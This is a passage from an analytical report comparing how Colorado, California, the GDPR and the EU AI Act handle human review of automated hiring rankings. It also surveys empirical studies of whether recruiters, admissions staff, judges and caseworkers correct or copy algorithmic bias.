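Colorado's law and its rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted the rules, which extend the law to automated decisions about existing loans. Staney wrote a day later that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

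It is less certain when anyone could enforce them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's earlier AI law, passed in 2024, and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint. On 27 April, according to the compliance company KPA, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement. The governor signed the new law on 14 May, replacing the old one before it took effect. KPA thought the new law removed the litigation's immediate practical impact.

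Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement remained suspended, and Staney wrote in December that it was on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Both reports postdate the change of law, so the pause probably still applied in early December. But it could end quickly, and an employer that had kept no records in the meantime would be unable to document the decisions it had already made.

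Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would be fairly gentle at first. According to *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law, only the Attorney General enforces the new duties, and applicants gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, he must give the company 60 days to do so before taking action. An applicant who thinks the ranking discriminated against her can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the Act specifies how to divide fault between the software's developer and the company that used it. The presumption does not help her prove discrimination, since it concerns only whether the software influenced the decision.

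### Business and consumer objections

Technology companies wanted Colorado to follow California. CCIA (2026), an industry association, told the state in July that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's and could disrupt routine business and hiring. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output.

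CCIA has a point about consistency, because an employer that recruits in both states must apply two different tests to the same recruiter. But its proposal is weaker than the California rule it cites. All three recruiters had full authority over the accounting applications, including the one who rejected 100 people with a click. A company can easily give a recruiter authority, which is why California also requires her to understand and analyse the output.

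Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that several provisions of an October draft went beyond the statute and asked the state to narrow the presumption. He also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or staged dates starting with the most important obligations, such as human review. The Attorney General had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind anyone later, and that the state had published no estimate of the rules' cost.

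The complaint about time is more persuasive. The state adopted the rules six weeks before they were due to take effect, and an employer cannot reconstruct in January what its recruiters read in November. The 60-day correction period gives an employer time to supply a missing notice, but it is little help in recreating a missing record of how somebody reached a decision. At the October hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

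Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) submitted comments in July with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They stressed that companies using these tools remain subject to Colorado's other laws, and cited the Federation's earlier calls for financial companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms. In October the three groups urged the state to strengthen the draft rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

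However carefully the recruiter reads, neither state's test asks whether the company could have used a less discriminatory ranking.

### What each test encourages

The laws treat the three recruiters as follows, assuming that the California employer is large enough to be covered.

| | One click for everyone | Ten seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated | Probably solely automated | Human, unless the reasoning in SCHUFA extends to the ranking |
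| UK law | Solely automated | Probably solely automated | Human |
| California | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

In both California and Colorado, a thorough review can take the software outside the rules, so the two states are closer than the wording of their tests suggests. They differ most when there is no evidence either way. If a California employer says that its recruiter analysed each application, the three-part test includes no presumption against that claim and somebody would have to investigate to check it, whereas a Colorado employer with no records is covered by the rules.

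This difference matters because it affects how much employers spend on recruiters. Suppose the accountant's employer fills 500 similar jobs a year. Spending ten seconds on each low-ranked application would take about 140 hours, while spending ten minutes on each would take more than 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time recruiters. In California, the employer would save the most money by paying for only the 140 hours and describing that work as analysis. That would break the rules, but applicants would have no particular reason to ask what the recruiter did, because the company would not have told them about the software.

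In Colorado the same employer would need evidence, and Staney doubts that many recruiting teams could produce it today. Recruiters have long recorded how fast they work but rarely how they decide. He also points out that employers bought these tools to process applications faster, and the rules now treat that speed as evidence against them.

But the employer could instead accept that the law covers its ranking, post a notice, write to the people it rejects, and review again only the applications of those who ask. That may well be cheaper than 8,300 hours of reading. Colorado's test could therefore lead to many more notices without much more reading. The accountant would still be better off, since she would at least learn that software had ranked her.

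The list of rebuttal evidence could also change recruiters' behaviour in less useful ways. Because departing from the software's output counts in the employer's favour, a cautious employer might tell its recruiters to move a few people up from the lower half of every ranking. Three such overrides among 100 applicants would look good in the employer's records but would be very little evidence of how recruiters had treated the other 97. Verdicts that recruiters wrote down before seeing any ranks would be better evidence, but then the ranking would save them hardly any time.

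An employer could also avoid Colorado's rules by changing the software. The statute exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they don't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Suppose the company replaced its ranking with short AI-written summaries, and the accountant's summary began with her three-year gap and left out most of her nine years of experience. That could put a recruiter off as much as a low rank. The Attorney General could argue that choosing what to leave out is an inference about her, but the company would reply that it had only asked for a summary.

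## Human review after someone has been refused

Suppose the accountant applied for the job in Colorado in 2027, after the state's new law on automated decisions had taken effect and any pause in enforcing it had ended. The company accepts that the law covers its ranking. The recruiter rejected the lower half of the list with one click, so nobody has read the accountant's application. Under the law, she can ask for a person to reconsider it.

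### From the rejection to an objection

The Colorado General Assembly requires the company to tell applicants about the software before using it. A prominent notice near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting the accountant, the company must describe its decision in plain language, explain what part the software played, and tell her about her rights. She can also ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the company 15 days to answer.

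This is much more than the email the accountant would otherwise have received, but it may not mention her career gap. *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules, also required companies to give the principal reasons for a refusal. In one of its examples, an employer tells a software developer that it refused her a promotion because of her performance scores over six years and her coding test result. A similar notice might tell the accountant that the main reason was her "employment history", which she could easily take to mean too little experience.

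Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on the October draft, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that an applicant who hears only that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If the employer tells him that it counted four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, he can check whether the record is right, whether the employer applied its requirement properly, and whether its conclusion follows.

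The accountant can also request her own data. In the August draft, this included her rank and everything about her that went into the software. Crenshaw objected to the same provision in the October draft, arguing that people could use their scores to figure out how a company's model works. One applicant could learn very little from one rank. Many applicants could learn more by pooling their ranks and applications, but anyone looking for discrimination has to do the same.

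Suppose the software misread a date and recorded her three-year gap as five years. She can ask the company to correct the error, and under the August draft the company would have had to decide again using the right date. That might move her from 120th to 110th, which is still in the lower half. She can't have the three-year gap corrected because it is accurate, and the statute doesn't require companies to correct scores, predictions or opinions. Her main objection is to how the company used an accurate fact, and she needs a human review to address that.

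### What the reviewer has to do

Colorado's statute defines *meaningful human review* as review by someone with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained and must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which here presumably means the accountant's application and not just her rank. The reviewer must not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand the software's purpose, its important limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

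Crenshaw complained that the October draft went beyond the statute, which he said requires only a trained person with authority to override. His account leaves out most of the statute's definition. But some details in the August draft did go further than the statute. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and senior managers could not steer the result. Without a rule like this, the recruiter could end up reviewing her own decision.

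According to Staney, the adopted rules give the company 10 days to confirm receipt of a request and 45 days to finish the review. If the company used all the time allowed, the accountant would get her answer 75 days after the rejection, even if she asked for a review on the day the notice arrived. The August draft would have suspended the refusal in the meantime "where possible". A landlord may be able to let a tenant stay that long, but few employers would keep an accounting job open for nearly eleven weeks.

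Staney also reports that AI "may not assist" in the review. This stops a company from asking a second model to confirm the first one's decision. A strict reading might also stop the reviewer from rerunning the ranking without the credit for unbroken employment, which would be the quickest way to find out whether the accountant lost her place because of the gap. Under the August draft, which contained the same ban, reviewers were also expected to check faulty software and repeat the decision, so the ban probably covers AI that advises the reviewer, not tests of the software under review.

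The draft matched the kind of review to the complaint. If the software had malfunctioned, the company could repair it and decide again. If the software had used the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would usually consider evidence from the applicant. For example, a tenant might lose her lease because of recorded violations, even though an investigation had cleared her of some of them. Rerunning the software would not help because it had no information about the investigation, so a person would have to read her evidence.

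In another, less reassuring example from the draft, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the required level. The reviewer can then confirm the refusal without looking at any other evidence. That may be sensible when a fixed cut-off decides the case. But a company could treat its ranking in the same way, confirming that the software had rewarded unbroken employment as intended and checking nothing else. Such a review would be hard to reconcile with the statute's requirements to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

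Whatever the result, the draft required written reasons that addressed the applicant's own evidence and did not just repeat a general explanation of how the software works. The company also had to record who did the review, when, and with what evidence.

### When a review costs too much

The statute requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Ogletree asked in May whether an employer with hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants would have to reconsider every one, and whether the answer would differ for fifteen people screened out by a résumé-sorting tool.

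The August draft listed factors for deciding whether a review was reasonable, including the harm to the applicant, whether the company could reverse it, the cost of the review, and the company's size. The company had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed a review was reasonable if the company had severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. Its examples apply this presumption to housing. One rejected job application would probably not qualify.

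The cost depends mainly on how many people ask for a review, and nobody can know that before the law takes effect. American health insurance offers a rough comparison. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed. In the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed refusals.

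These figures include refusals by people as well as by software. We can't tell from the success rates how many of the refusals nobody appealed were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures do show that most people don't appeal, even when money or medical treatment is at stake. A patient may have a doctor to help with the paperwork, but a rejected job applicant usually has no such help and may have found another job by the time the notice comes.

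An employer that fills 500 jobs like the accounting post rejects about 50,000 people a year. If 1% of them ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the total is 500 hours, which is hard to call unreasonable. At 12%, the total is 6,000 hours, not far below the 8,300 the employer would have spent giving every low-ranked application ten minutes at the start. The limit on cost therefore matters most when many applicants object to the same software, but widespread objections would also be a good reason to examine that software.

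Colorado may never publish figures on how these reviews turn out. From January 2028 the Attorney General must report each year on enforcement actions and on how many companies received time to correct violations, but he doesn't have to report how many people asked for a review or how often reviewers reversed a decision. Companies must keep records for three years, so he could ask for them, but he has few people to read them. For the 2026–27 budget year the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the new law, based on an estimate that it would need less than half of one full-time employee. An applicant who receives a careless review can complain to him, but the law gives her no new right to sue over it.

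### Contesting a decision in the EU

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest a decision. It applies to solely automated decisions that are based on a contract or on the person's consent. A law that authorises automation must provide its own safeguards. The accountant could rely on Article 22(3) against an employer whose recruiter clicked once. If the recruiter had spent 17 hours reading, the accountant could rely on it only if the ranking itself counted as the decision, as SCHUFA's score did.

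The article doesn't describe the reviewer in the detail that Colorado does. European regulators' guidelines add that the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person who was refused adds. A company normally has one month to respond, plus two more if the request is complex. Unlike an applicant in Colorado, the accountant could take the company to court herself if it ignored her.

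Someone who has been refused would have trouble contesting a decision that she didn't understand. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

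If the company had to give the accountant that kind of explanation, she would learn that she was refused because of the gap and that she would have come 70th without it. The Court also considered explanations that would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. In such cases the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. If the accountant wanted to compare herself with other applicants, she might therefore get some of that information, but only after a further dispute.

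Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the accountant could use this right even if a recruiter had read every application. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider the decision. It is also unclear whether she could rely on it yet. Lawmakers didn't postpone the article itself, but they postponed the rules on classifying systems as high-risk to December 2027, and an employer could argue that its software doesn't count as high-risk until those rules apply.

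### California's opt-out and appeal

California's rules start earlier in the process. According to Zweifel-Keegan, by the time a business collects people's information, it must tell them what kinds of data affect the software's output, what part a human plays, and how it would decide about someone who opted out. It must then either let people opt out and use another process for them, or let them appeal the decision to a person who can overturn it.

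An opt-out would have let the accountant avoid being ranked by the software, but she would have had to choose it before she had any reason to distrust the ranking. She might also have worried that an employer would be less interested in applicants who made extra work by opting out. An appeal lets her see the result before deciding whether to ask for human review, though by then someone else may have the job.

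She may get neither. Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for software that an employer uses solely to assess how well applicants would do a job, as long as the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The accountant's employer would say that its ranking qualifies. To rebut this, she would have to show that the ranking discriminates or doesn't work, without the appeal in which she had hoped to raise the question. The employer itself is the first to assess whether the ranking discriminates.

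She could still ask how the software had processed her data, what output it had produced and how the employer had used it. That would help her more than appealing to a reviewer who knew nothing about the other applicants.

### Why a review of one file seldom finds discrimination

Individual review works well for mistakes like the misread date. The accountant knows her own career better than the company does, she can prove the correct date with a document, and nobody has to look at the other 199 applications. It can also work for some discrimination claims. An applicant whose disability makes a timed online test unfair can ask for a different test, because disability law requires employers to consider what that person needs.

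The accountant's complaint is about the rule's effect on women as a group, so comparing her with one man cannot show whether there was indirect discrimination. Suppose the reviewer takes her complaint seriously and finds a man with a three-year gap and similar experience whom the software ranked just as low. This is some evidence against direct discrimination, but the reviewer might also conclude, without enough evidence, that the software had treated her fairly.

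The reviewer may also agree with her and move her up. That would help her, but the same ranking would still have rejected 64 other women. If 12% of the rejected applicants asked for a review, about eight women and four men would ask. If reviewers reversed half of those rejections, 39 women and 67 men would go forward, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.54 to 0.58. Raising the ratio to four-fifths through reviews of women's applications alone would take 17 reversals. At the same success rate, more than half of the rejected women would have to ask for a review.

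Reviews could widen the gap even if the reviewer judged each application carefully and fairly. If only two of the women but eight of the men asked for a review, and all ten succeeded, the ratio would fall to 0.51.

A company also has some reason to settle complaints one at a time. The applicants who ask for a review are probably the ones most likely to sue, and the company can offer each of them an interview without changing how it ranks applicants. An applicant who gets an interview has much less reason to bring a discrimination claim, although the interview does not protect the company from one in Colorado, where the statute provides that complying with its procedures is no defence under other laws.

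### What an applicant needs to raise discrimination

The accountant would first need to know how many men and women had applied and how many of each had gone forward. The company could give her those totals without identifying anyone, unless the groups were very small. The August draft expressly allowed companies to tell people how common each of the software's outputs was, but it did not mention a breakdown by sex. It also did not require companies to disclose anything of this kind, and a company has little reason to volunteer figures that could support a claim against it.

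She would also need to know that the gap had lowered her rank, and roughly by how much. The review could help with this even if she lost. If the reviewer wrote that she had ranked low because of three years out of work, she would have evidence of the rule she wanted to challenge. A lawyer or an equality body could then ask the company why it used the rule and whether it had tried any alternatives.

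The accountant's complaint would have to reach someone inside the company who could change the ranking. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review gives the reviewer authority over her rejection, but not over the software that will rank the next 200 applicants. A reviewer who suspected a wider problem would have to pass the complaint to the company's equality lawyer, which the definition does not require.

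## What reviewers do when they see an algorithm's output

The laws on human review rest on the assumption that a person who looks at the accountant's application will notice if the software has treated her unfairly. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption with recruiters, bank staff, admissions officers, child-protection workers and judges. In some of these settings, people reduced a disparity the software alone would have produced, while in others they copied it and sometimes added one of their own.

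Human review of the accounting ranking could fail in several ways. One recruiter assumes that the women in the lower half belong there, which is automation bias. Another often overrides the software, but mostly to the benefit of men. She forgives a man's year of travel but not a woman's year at home. This is *selective override*, which means departing from the output more readily for some groups than for others. A third recruiter has no such preference and would gladly correct a mistake, but her screen shows that the accountant ranked 120th without giving a reason. Telling recruiters to trust the software less might reduce automation bias, but it would also give a prejudiced recruiter more room to act on her preferences, and it would not explain the accountant's rank.

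### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, Jobindex's software has offered them 100 recommended CVs at the start of each search, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the two ways of working across 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

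Kaya and Bogers measure gender balance with a form of the impact ratio that they call "conditional". They divide the share of women's CVs that recruiters chose by the share of men's. The only condition is that the CV was online, so both shares include people of every occupation, and a ratio below 1 does not show that recruiters passed over equally qualified women. For example, a search for an electrician will mostly turn up men, because 81% of the electricians' CVs are men's.

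| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if Jobindex had simply contacted its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations and then searched for more people | 0.85 |
| Of these, people they took from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| Of these, people they found in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

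On this measure the recruiters clearly did better than the software, even when they were choosing from its list. They did so although Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention made the difference, because the ratio rose at each step from the CVs that recruiters glanced at, to those they opened, to the people they contacted. They also suspect that the software learned its preference for men from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos, which would mean that the recruiters were partly correcting a bias it had picked up from recruiters' earlier choices.

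Kaya and Bogers go further and call the combination of people and software "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence for this is weaker because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for, instead of having them assigned at random. They often based the choice on the industry and how hard the post seemed to fill. The published figures suggest that the two sets of vacancies did differ. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. Recruiters improved on the software by roughly 0.14 when they used its list and 0.13 when they ignored it, so most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters and software may come from the mix of jobs.

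Occupations also differ widely around the average of 0.85. When Kaya and Bogers compared only people in the same job category, men were more likely to hear from a recruiter in 85% of the 87 categories. Among people with childcare CVs, most of them women, women were 0.73 times as likely as men to hear from one. Among senior managers, most of them men, women were 1.39 times as likely. The shortage of female electricians can't explain those figures, although differences in experience might. Jobindex also doesn't learn who eventually gets the job, but it does see how people reply, and the more balanced lists drew no fewer positive answers than the others.

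### Admissions officers who saw one of two scores

The Danish figures record what recruiters chose, but not whether the software changed their decisions. Testing that requires showing reviewers different outputs for similar people and comparing the decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did this for *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions round. They built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different sets of past applications. Each model scored every applicant's likelihood of admission from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

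The models disagreed about 14,305 of the applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, too little to distinguish from random variation. The effect didn't grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, and Lee and colleagues found no sign of it in any demographic group they examined.

This is good evidence that experienced staff do not simply follow a score, but the result is less precise than it sounds. The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point, but only about 4% of the applicants in question got in, and going from 4% to 5% would improve someone's chances by a quarter. The two scores also usually differed by only a couple of steps, so the experiment is little evidence of how staff would react to a 2 for somebody who deserved a 9.

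The study also did not test whether admissions officers correct bias. If both models undervalued applicants from poor schools, staff could have ignored every difference between the two scores and still been influenced by the error both scores shared. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they can't tell whether the officers paid little attention to the scores or used them while allowing for some error. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved an early look, with no cut-off, and staff also had essays and recommendation letters to read. The accountant's recruiter, by contrast, works with a ranked list that has a cut-off in the middle.

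### Following biased recommendations

People followed software far more closely in an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the résumés came from white men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all invented and equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified decoy, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who picked it. Each remaining selection therefore included two men from one group and one from the other.

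Participants chose first without help and then with advice from a simulated AI. These are the results for the eight well-paid occupations.

| Advice from the simulated AI | How often participants chose two white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Recommended one candidate from each group | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Recommended only the white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
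| Recommended only the other group | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés. The AI with this bias favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time, so the headline of the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) is a fair description. Judging the recommendations to be poor did little to protect participants from their influence. Among those who did, the most extreme bias against white candidates still reduced the chance of choosing a white majority by about 45 percentage points.

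The AI recommended two of the four candidates and the participant had to choose three, so the 90% figure means that nine times in ten the participant took both recommended candidates and added one of the others. Participants lost nothing by doing this, since all four were equally good and no real job was at stake. A recruiter who had to live with her choice might look harder. But near-ties are common when 200 people apply for one job, and a small push from the software can then decide who gets an interview. Each participant also made only a few choices and had no colleagues, training or company policy to rely on.

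The two experiments can't show whether professionals resist software and amateurs follow it, because the experiments also differed in almost every other way. The admissions scores included no explicit recommendation, and the disagreement between the two models was not a deliberate preference for one race.

When people see an algorithm's advice may also matter. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, describes an earlier laboratory study in which participants predicted reoffending, then saw an algorithm's advice, and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Wilson's participants saw the recommendation while they were still reading the résumés.

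Experience does not guarantee good review either. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they were given the better of two AI systems, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Lee and colleagues summarise another study, in which people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, where stepping in could have helped most.

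### Telling people about the bias

Wilson's participants didn't know that the AI preferred one race. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what happens when people do know. In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, who chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or to lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

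The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told those with an AI which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

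People were as likely to accept a recommendation from the AI they had been warned was discriminatory as from the fair one, and their review did not prevent the discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) summarised the experiment for policymakers and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough.

That conclusion is sound, but automation bias may not be the whole explanation. The professionals were paid for picking good performers, and in the researchers' checks the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%. Anyone who suspected that the generic model was more accurate had a financial reason to follow its discriminatory advice. Employers create similar incentives when they reward recruiters for results and leave fairness up to them. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said that in their own work they put the company's interests first when those conflicted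 with fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm.

The fair AI reduced bias between men and women but not between Germans and Italians, because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. At the start, participants had rated gender the least important of the applicants' characteristics and were almost evenly split on whether they preferred men. On nationality, Germans tended to favour Germans and Italians to favour Italians. So the fair AI helped most where people had little wish to override it. An older experiment, which Kaya and Bogers cite, gave people lists of candidates with equal numbers of men and women. This removed gender bias in some professions but not in others where people had strong preferences.

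A more detailed warning might work better than a general one. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart showing how strongly an AI was biased, which ethnic group it was biased against, and which facts about a prisoner contributed most. The participants were 48 Americans with no legal training, half Black and half white. Each granted or refused parole in 8 cases alone, in 16 with advice from a simulated AI, and in 32 with both the advice and the chart.

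The researchers measured how much more accurate each person was about one race than the other. That gap averaged 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the AI's advice and 11 with the chart. Gaps between the sexes fell by similar amounts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants' agreement with the AI fell only slightly, from 59% of cases to 57%. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people fairer.

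A simpler explanation is that the gaps shrank because people answered more questions. Suppose a participant has no bias and judges 60% of cases correctly. In the first condition she sees four Black and four white prisoners, and by luck alone her accuracy on the two groups will differ by an average of about 27 percentage points. With eight of each race, the average gap falls to about 20 points, and with sixteen it falls to about 14. The reported gaps are close to these figures or slightly below them. Daish and colleagues say they checked for this problem in a simulation beforehand and found that the extra variability was not significant, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

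In the experiment, the AI's advice was right half the time and the charts contained randomly generated numbers, so studying them could not have improved anyone's decisions. When asked which group the AI was biased against, participants answered correctly 60% of the time. Charts of this kind may still help people, but testing that would require an experiment with the same number of cases in each condition.

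### Whose cases judges override

American courts have used risk scores long enough to provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The scores predict whether a defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date, and judges are free to ignore them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often do, and found little sign of automation bias. It is more useful to ask which defendants benefit when judges ignore the scores.

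Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. In work published in 2024, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges departed from the score's advice in a consistent pattern. Judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and a defendant's employment and marital status also predicted leniency. But Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice and their other characteristics would suggest.

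These departures are not all mistakes. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges regard it as a reason to punish less. A sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk, and the score measures only risk. Leniency towards the young may even have helped Black defendants as a group, since they tend to be younger than white defendants in American criminal data. The racial pattern is much harder to justify. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges may be harsher on people outside their own group, though judges also see things in court that are missing from researchers' data.

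Lee and colleagues describe a similar result from Kentucky, where a reform used risk scores to set a recommended default for bail. Alex Albright compared Black and white defendants in similar positions and found that judges more often overrode the default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants. The judges' discretion widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

Reviewers who override software selectively can create a disparity where the software had none. Suppose the accountant's employer replaces its ranking with one that puts 50 women and 50 men in the lower half. A recruiter reads those 100 applications and moves up 15 men and 5 women. Now 65 men and 55 women go forward, an impact ratio of 0.85, and her changes caused the whole gap. An auditor who tested only the software would find no disparity. Under Colorado's rules, her 20 overrides would count as evidence that she had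 reviewed the applications independently.

Laboratory research had already raised the concern that people use the same advice differently for different groups. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw an algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions about defendants than people who did not, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

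The strongest evidence from a working court comes from the first randomised trial, in which the court received a widely used pretrial score for only some of the defendants in 1,891 cases. When it had the score, its decision matched the recommendation 70% of the time. But the score did not significantly change how often the court detained people who would not have reoffended or released people who did, and this was true across race and gender. The high rate of agreement is therefore little evidence that the score influenced decisions, since a judge may agree with a score that confirms what he already thought.

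Reviews of other studies reach similar conclusions. One combined 22 before-and-after comparisons and found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but rated more than half of the comparisons as at serious risk of bias. Another looked at 21 articles for effects on racial and ethnic disparities and found little evidence of any, but judged few of the studies to be good. On this evidence, risk scores have changed American courts less than either their supporters or their critics expected. The courts may still treat people unequally, because a score that doesn't change decisions leaves existing disparities in place.

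### When staff lack the facts they need

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration's risk model sent the applications with the highest scores to staff, who checked them by hand. A 2021 investigation by the human rights organisation Amnesty International found that the staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. Although people handled these files, the scandal is usually told as a story about an algorithm. Gaudeul and colleagues, for instance, list it among the scandals over automated decision systems.

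A civil servant in that position knew only that the system had flagged the family as suspicious. She couldn't tell whether the reason was an odd invoice or the mother's passport, so she couldn't correct for the passport's influence. She could ask for documents, and the administration could stop the family's payments while it investigated. If a document was missing, she had little discretion to be lenient. For years the administration interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

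Automation bias may have played a part, since people are more inclined to look for fraud in a flagged file. But even a sceptical and fair-minded reviewer could not have removed the discrimination by checking files well. Suppose one application in ten contains a mistake, among Dutch and foreign parents alike, and the model's flags are no better than chance at finding these mistakes. The model sends staff 20 of every 100 applications from foreign parents and 5 of every 100 from Dutch parents. If the staff judge each file perfectly, they will still find mistakes by 2 in every 100 foreign parents but only 1 in every 200 Dutch parents. The discrimination lies in which applications the model selected, and reviewers never see the rest.

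Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information to work with. They answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. An algorithm gives each report a risk score. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers led by Hao-Fei Cheng found that the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated was 9% with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

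Another study of child-protection hotline staff, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, looked at cases in which the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the child's risk. The workers were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they must have noticed that the number did not fit what they knew about the family.

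A smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions. They may have corrected an injustice by declining to investigate Black families whose risk the algorithm had overestimated, or they may have left some of those children in danger. The evidence on wrong scores makes the first explanation more likely, because it suggests that the workers could tell good scores from bad ones and were not just evening out the rates between races.

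### Where review reduced a disparity

The call workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they used it case by case. Something similar may explain the results in Denmark, where recruiters read whole CVs and could search the database for people the software had missed. The people they found themselves after looking at the recommendations were the most balanced group. Time may have helped too, since Kaya and Bogers suspect that the balance worsened in busy months because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in those months.

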